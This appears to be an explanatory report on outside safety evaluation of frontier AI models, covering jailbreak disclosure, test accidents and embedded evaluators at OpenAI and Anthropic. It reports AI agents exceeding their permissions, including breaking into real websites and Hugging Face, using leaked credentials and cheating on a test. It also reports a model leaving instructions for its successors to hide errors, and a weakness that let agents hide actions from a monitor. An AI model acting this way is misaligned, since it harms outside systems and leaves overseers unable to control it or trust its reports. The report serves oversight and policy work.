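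A shared centre would have to limit who sees a report, because criminals could also use an unrepaired jailbreak. Like open calls for proposals, it would also have to deal with too many submissions. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, announced that they were ending their bug bounty after receiving too many worthless reports, many of them written by AI. A standard form would help only if it required evidence that someone could check quickly, such as a record of the flaw occurring several times.

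### Accidents during outside tests

Testers sometimes have to switch off a safeguard to learn what a model could do without it, and the model may then cause harm during the test. This happened in July 2026 at AISI and at Irregular, a private security firm that tests models for AI companies. OpenAI (2026) described both accidents on 4 August.

AISI had instructed AI agents to break into a simulated network. It gave them live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and ran them without the filters that normally block hacking. The instructions listed the simulated systems the agents were allowed to attack and several they were not, but didn't explain what the agents were allowed to do on the internet.

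AISI later identified 19 events in which agents had gone too far. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. Sol opened accounts with outside services and used a login credential that another agent had left in public view. It also tried and failed to put a server containing attack code on the public internet. There is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

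The test began on 25 July. Three days later AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August.

The OpenAI system card, published on 9 July, mentions an earlier AISI test in which the same model faced an impossible task and ran code on an outside service, setting off a security alert. Both organisations therefore had reason to expect trouble when they gave the model a hard task and an internet connection.

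In Irregular's tests, the models were not supposed to have internet access and were told they had none, but a configuration error connected them. One test used an invented target whose name happened to belong to a real website. The model broke into the site through a basic security flaw, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular stopped the tests and informed the people affected. By early August it had found no damage beyond the site's own data, but it was still investigating.

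Like OpenAI, Anthropic had this problem. It had reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, and it planned an independent review by METR.

In OpenAI's account of the July accidents, nobody took full responsibility. OpenAI traced the accident at Irregular to the firm's misconfigured environment. AISI named the missing instructions about the internet as a possible contributing cause. OpenAI stressed that neither test reflected how its models ordinarily behave in public use. It also promised to review how it assesses requests for internet access and weaker safeguards, so it had some part in setting the test conditions. In another August statement, OpenAI said it would give outside testers recommended security controls for risky tests.

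As in the earlier example of a shared alarm, each side can assume the other will deal with a danger. OpenAI knew more about how persistent its model was, while AISI and Irregular knew how they had built their test networks. Before such a test, the two sides could agree in writing that the tester is accountable for containment and the developer for supplying a model with its safeguards off. Either should be able to stop the test. It might also have helped if someone at Irregular had tried to open an outside website from the test machine before starting the model.

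### Testers who judge their own advice

Irregular investigated its own accident and is writing a paper on how to run such tests safely. Its staff know the test environment better than anyone, but they have reason to prefer explanations that make the error look minor. Accountants call this a self-review threat. People who helped produce something tend to overlook its faults, from pride or because the assumptions behind it still seem reasonable to them.

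American law limits the other work that accounting firms can do for companies they audit. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, earned $25 million for the audit in 2000 and $27 million for other services, including consulting. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding its debts. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from designing their clients' financial information systems and from doing several other kinds of work for them.

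The test-and-repair cycle creates a milder form of the problem. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that outside evaluators should check companies' claims independently and also work with them as constructive partners to improve safety. After months of weekly meetings, a tester may have suggested some of the repairs, come to like the engineers, and stopped questioning a design decision that everybody accepted in the first month. When AISI judged OpenAI's safeguards favourably in 2025, it was partly judging its own work.

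AISI does not seem to have become lenient, since it later reported new jailbreaks in every round of testing with GPT-5.6. A jailbreak is also a fairly objective finding. The self-review problem is worse when a tester must judge whether an argument is convincing or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. AISI thought the science was too immature for independent evaluators to certify a system as safe, which is another reason not to treat its approval of a safeguard as final.

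Outsiders can play a much larger role in design. Anthropic developed a filter for dangerous nuclear questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the filter is already in use and early data suggest that it works well. Involving the agency made sense because it has knowledge that no AI company could get elsewhere. But if its experts overlooked a kind of dangerous question when they helped design the filter, they would probably leave it out of a test of the filter too.

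One precaution is for testers to report weaknesses without choosing the repair. This preserves some independence, but the company loses useful advice when a tester knows a good solution. Another is to bring in new testers for the final round, but they would lack the experience that makes a long collaboration productive. OpenAI values testers who have worked on several launches because they already know its safeguards.

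A developer could use both kinds of tester. In the network example, the specialist who has followed the stored copy of the web through three designs would check that the engineers had closed the holes she reported. A second specialist, who had taken no part in the earlier discussions, would then attack the finished system. He might spend his first week learning what she already knew, so the developer would have to allow for that week before starting training.

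## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

A specialist who attacks a finished system has to rely on the developer's account of how it was developed. In the autumn of 2026, several AI companies offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company, read training records and question staff, with access close to an employee's. Evaluators, critics and the companies have since argued about how much access these embedded evaluators should have.

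### From the Hugging Face break-in to the September pledges

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigate the break-in. They planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the agents' transcripts, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set only on the last visit.

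Three people could not read that much material in six days, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the researchers themselves considered these agents much less reliable than people. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Better access alone would not have solved this problem, because a company's agents can produce text far faster than evaluators can read it.

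OpenAI removed non-public information from the published report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented, but they stood by their findings and said nothing else important to the report's conclusions had been removed. Evaluators can feel pressure even when no one at the company applies it. According to a Reuters article in The Indian Express, METR and Redwood did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and this affected how they wrote, edited and redacted the report.

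On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models' abilities more slowly. In it he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Independent evaluation was one of its four safety measures, but the signatories did not specify how to carry it out.

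### What each level of access can establish

The EU's code of practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators appropriate access but does not define the term. In January 2026, Jacob Charnock and colleagues proposed a taxonomy to make it more precise. They treat access to the model, information about it and the time allowed as separate questions and define three levels, which they think correspond to different standards in the code.

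Charnock and colleagues intended their levels for tests of dangerous abilities. The table applies the levels to the network example and adds a row for embedded evaluators.

| Access | What the evaluator can use | What this could show |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers, with minimal information about it | Whether the model tries to reach forbidden computers in the evaluator's own tests |
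| Grey-box | A partial view of how the model works, with substantial information | Whether the model seems to recognise those tests |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal calculations, with comprehensive information | Whether more training, or a change to those calculations, brings out the behaviour |
| Embedded | Earlier versions of the model, training records and staff | When the behaviour began, what encouraged it, and how the company responded |

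If a model behaves well in a black-box test, where the evaluator sees only its outputs, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model is safe or has detected the test. An evaluator with grey-box access might find a sentence in the model's reasoning about who is watching. Even access to the full weights would not give the evaluator a list of the websites that the model contacted in training.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An embedded evaluator could give every checkpoint the same test to find when the model starts trying to get round the network filter. The evaluator could then look up the tasks the model was training on at that time and check whether it earned a reward for getting round the filter. The evaluator could also check the logs to see whether an alarm went off, and ask the engineers on duty what they did about it.

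Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a model's last checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that some of the worst dangers could arise earlier, while the developer is using a new model internally. A model with unintended goals might, for example, run copies of itself without permission or interfere with its successor's training.

"Employee-like" access is a vague standard because employees have different levels of access. An accountant at the developer, for example, probably can't open the training code. In October, METR proposed a more useful standard, under which evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. That would include the training code. The access then depends on the question, and a company that refuses part of it has to explain why its own researchers need something that the evaluator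 does not.

### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On 18 September, Anthropic announced Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty will attack Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess whether they act as intended. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about their release, speak directly to employees, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. It also says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, just as a nuclear plant operator remains responsible for safety when it hires contractors.

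Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for this work. Anthropic pays for Accenture's part directly. The agreement is not exclusive, so Anthropic can add other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. If Faculty wrote a damaging report about Claude, it would be criticising a product that its parent company helps to sell. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report, or who should fund them.

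### OpenAI's agreements with four groups

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a research company that analyses models' internal calculations.

| Evaluator | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | It may interview only staff whom OpenAI has approved |
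| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Within the chosen run, METR can set its own priorities, sample checkpoints, and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour and had asked to analyse incidents inside the company. If models misbehaved in two of a developer's ten runs, an evaluator who examined one run at random would have a 20 percent chance of seeing the problem. OpenAI's largest run is a better choice than a random one because it probably produces one of the most capable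 models, but METR won't learn from it how OpenAI handles its other runs. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a broader METR assessment of its monitors, though the two have not settled the scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot. From early December, Transluce staff have six weeks on site with access to a handful of models, the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier runs, and safety-case documents. OpenAI must approve each staff member. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

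If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of OpenAI's foundation. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. This partly makes up for the ban on publishing results about internal models, because someone with authority over the company will read them. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, which would also cover how test results affect model release decisions.

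### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research planned to send six people to OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo said it would look for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the training or controls that keep it, or its successors, acting as intended. One reason to look for this is that, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users.

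Apollo is to test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that anyone monitoring a model's reasoning could detect plans for it. To test the claim about training, Apollo can read the model's reasoning on a task alongside the reward it received. If models often earned high rewards after concealing mistakes, training may have taught them to do so.

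The claim about detection matters for the other three. If a model can plan subversion without writing anything suspicious, Apollo will find nothing in the model's reasoning, however many transcripts it reads, and would have to rely more on what the model did.

OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not because it looks bad for the company. According to terms quoted by Zvi, OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, from its two public reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions.

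Interviews have stricter rules. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI decides who is authorised. If another employee approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

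Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that nobody answered an alarm for a whole weekend. If Apollo has the monitoring records, it can confirm the story without OpenAI's help. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI. OpenAI has some incentive to confirm harmless statements, because readers will suspect the worst about any it declines to confirm. But this incentive weakens if OpenAI refuses often, since readers then can't tell whether OpenAI is protecting an embarrassing fact or an ordinary trade secret.

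### The disagreement over Apollo's scope

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at the safety research group Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive conclusion. Apollo had earlier called the pilot an ambitious first step but said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

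OpenAI called Meinke's complaint a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). A technical employee there replied that the part in question was the full training run of the company's next frontier model, according to *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (Elbadil, 2026).

If the employee is right, Apollo has access to a complete run of a new frontier model, which could provide good evidence about whether training encourages subversion. But it would provide much less evidence about another of the four claims, whether models have attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them. The November announcement had promised access to several selected models, both public and unreleased, as well as to monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged.

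The dispute also shows why Apollo's right to discuss its working conditions matters. Without that right, the public might have learned only months later, or never, that the evaluators and the company disagreed about what they were evaluating.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have editorial independence. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, in private, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position towards some evaluators.

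The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got used to working together. This may apply to Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve the full text of reports, that it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether there were major redactions.

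Both companies fear that evaluators will take their methods to rivals. They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators and banning evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The ban would do little harm if it applied only to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR could not work inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, and few other groups could take its place. An evaluator who has seen several companies' monitors can also more easily notice when one of them is unusually weak.

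Outside evaluators sometimes can't prove a conclusion without publishing a trade secret. For example, to prove that training encourages models to hide mistakes, Apollo would need to publish exactly how OpenAI rewards a model for finishing a task, which would interest a competitor. A redacted report could still state the conclusion, but readers would have to trust Apollo. One remedy is to let a second evaluator under the same confidentiality rules check the unredacted evidence and say publicly whether it supports the conclusion.

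OpenAI's terms for outside assessors have become more open. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts, which required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything and to keep the contract terms confidential. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood took part in a short embedded pilot, separate from the Hugging Face investigation. They could publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. By contrast, Apollo and Transluce have published their main terms and may say when redactions affected their conclusions.

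A reader who doesn't know about the redactions cannot tell an evaluator who found no problems from one who found several and had to leave them out. Knowing that OpenAI removed something lets the reader judge how much to trust the rest, even without knowing what was removed.

### Who pays the evaluators

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on embedded evaluation. They said that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, that evaluators should not do other significant business with those companies, and that evaluators' pay should never depend on their findings. They also called for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. By October the letter had more than 200 signatures.

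These conditions allow Anthropic to pay Accenture for the evaluation, but the joint business group looks like the kind of tie the signatories wanted to rule out. Anthropic says that governments or a common pool should provide the money in the long run, and that it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent. It is also discussing a trial with METR, in which METR would use its own funds.

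An evaluator's independence can be questioned even if it takes no money from AI companies. METR says it accepts none from the companies or their executives, but the Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a workspace. Goodfire's position is less clear. Zvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire apparently values its independence, but a possible future sale could still make it reluctant to offend OpenAI.

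Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood's worry about deterring other developers illustrates her point, since they could have that worry without earning money from OpenAI. A common fund would not solve this. Evaluators could be blunter if a law guaranteed them access that a developer could not withdraw after a bad report.

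### How far OpenAI's pilot falls short

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objected that the company can often approve both the members of the evaluation team and the staff they meet.

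Zvi welcomed the pilot and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners, but he makes the more basic criticism that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and keeps its commitments. He considers this check the main job of an embedded evaluator, and Anthropic included it in its description of the role. In the network example, an evaluator might establish that the model tried to reach a forbidden server and that the monitor detected the attempt, without learning whether anyone then paused the training as the company's rules required.

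OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the outside evaluators over time. The evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can request an official statement about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was sharing some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The resources offered include source code, training data and monitoring systems, which outsiders have rarely seen.

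The lack of standards is a good reason to start with a pilot, but it does not explain why OpenAI promised employee-like access in September and offered something much narrower in November. OpenAI described the pilot as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, and ITPro took this as a sign of political pressure. Zvi noticed that the company did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to keep evaluators out of Slack, where employees also discuss pay, health and unrelated products, but it could let evaluators search the channels about a particular training run.

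OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, which made the rules about talking to evaluators more important. According to Zvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. OpenAI says they broke its procedures for sharing information, while the researchers say they were doing their jobs. Both accounts could be true if staff and managers understood the procedures differently.

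One of the three, Mikita Balesni, later said that during his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. He and the other two consider the November agreements a retreat from that promise and argue that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. The three may be biased against OpenAI because they were dismissed, but Transluce's own description of its access supports their view that it falls short of Altman's promise.

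If employees think they could be fired for answering honestly, evaluators will learn little from interviewing them, even if the company has approved them for interview. A written rule that lets employees discuss anything within the agreed scope, and names someone to settle doubtful cases in advance, would protect both the staff and the company's secrets.

### Can embedded evaluators change a safety measure?

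The summer pilot is the best evidence so far. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had one researcher at OpenAI examining the system that monitors the company's own agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor (CNA, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

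OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using. It was expanding its monitoring system during the pilot and said the findings had helped strengthen that system. The evaluators therefore influenced a safety measure while its design was still changing, which evaluators who see only a finished model cannot do. But OpenAI decided what to fix and how, and METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their summary.

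Under the November agreements, Apollo, METR and Transluce can examine OpenAI's models, monitors and tests and report what they find, but none of the published terms lets them block a training run or requires OpenAI to adopt a recommendation. They have more information than most public-interest groups in Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, but they cannot enforce anything if OpenAI ignores them. Transluce's appeal to the board committee comes closest to an enforcement power, though the committee belongs to OpenAI's own foundation.

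Transluce may still affect future safety measures more than its title suggests. It is assessing the tests OpenAI uses to find deception and other misbehaviour. If Transluce shows that a test misses a common kind of deception and OpenAI improves the test, its engineers will have a different target when they train the next model.

Goodfire goes further, because its researchers may find the cause of a problem and help remove it during training. This makes its work the clearest case of joint design among the four, but also the least useful as an independent check. If Goodfire helped correct a model, another evaluator should judge whether the correction worked.

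Letting the other three choose the repairs would have the same drawback. OpenAI could give them more influence without that drawback by promising to answer each serious finding in writing before the next stage of training, and by letting the evaluators check any repair. It did something similar after the outside review of gpt-oss in 2025. Such a promise matters most for findings that arrive during training, because a public report four months later may describe a model the company has already replaced.

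In the network example, an embedded evaluator might see in the training records that the model has begun sending messages through one of the approved websites. She could show the engineers which tasks had rewarded this, and they could remove the site the same day. If they kept the site because too many tasks needed it, she could record their reasons and appeal to the board committee, but the training would continue unless someone at the company agreed to stop it.
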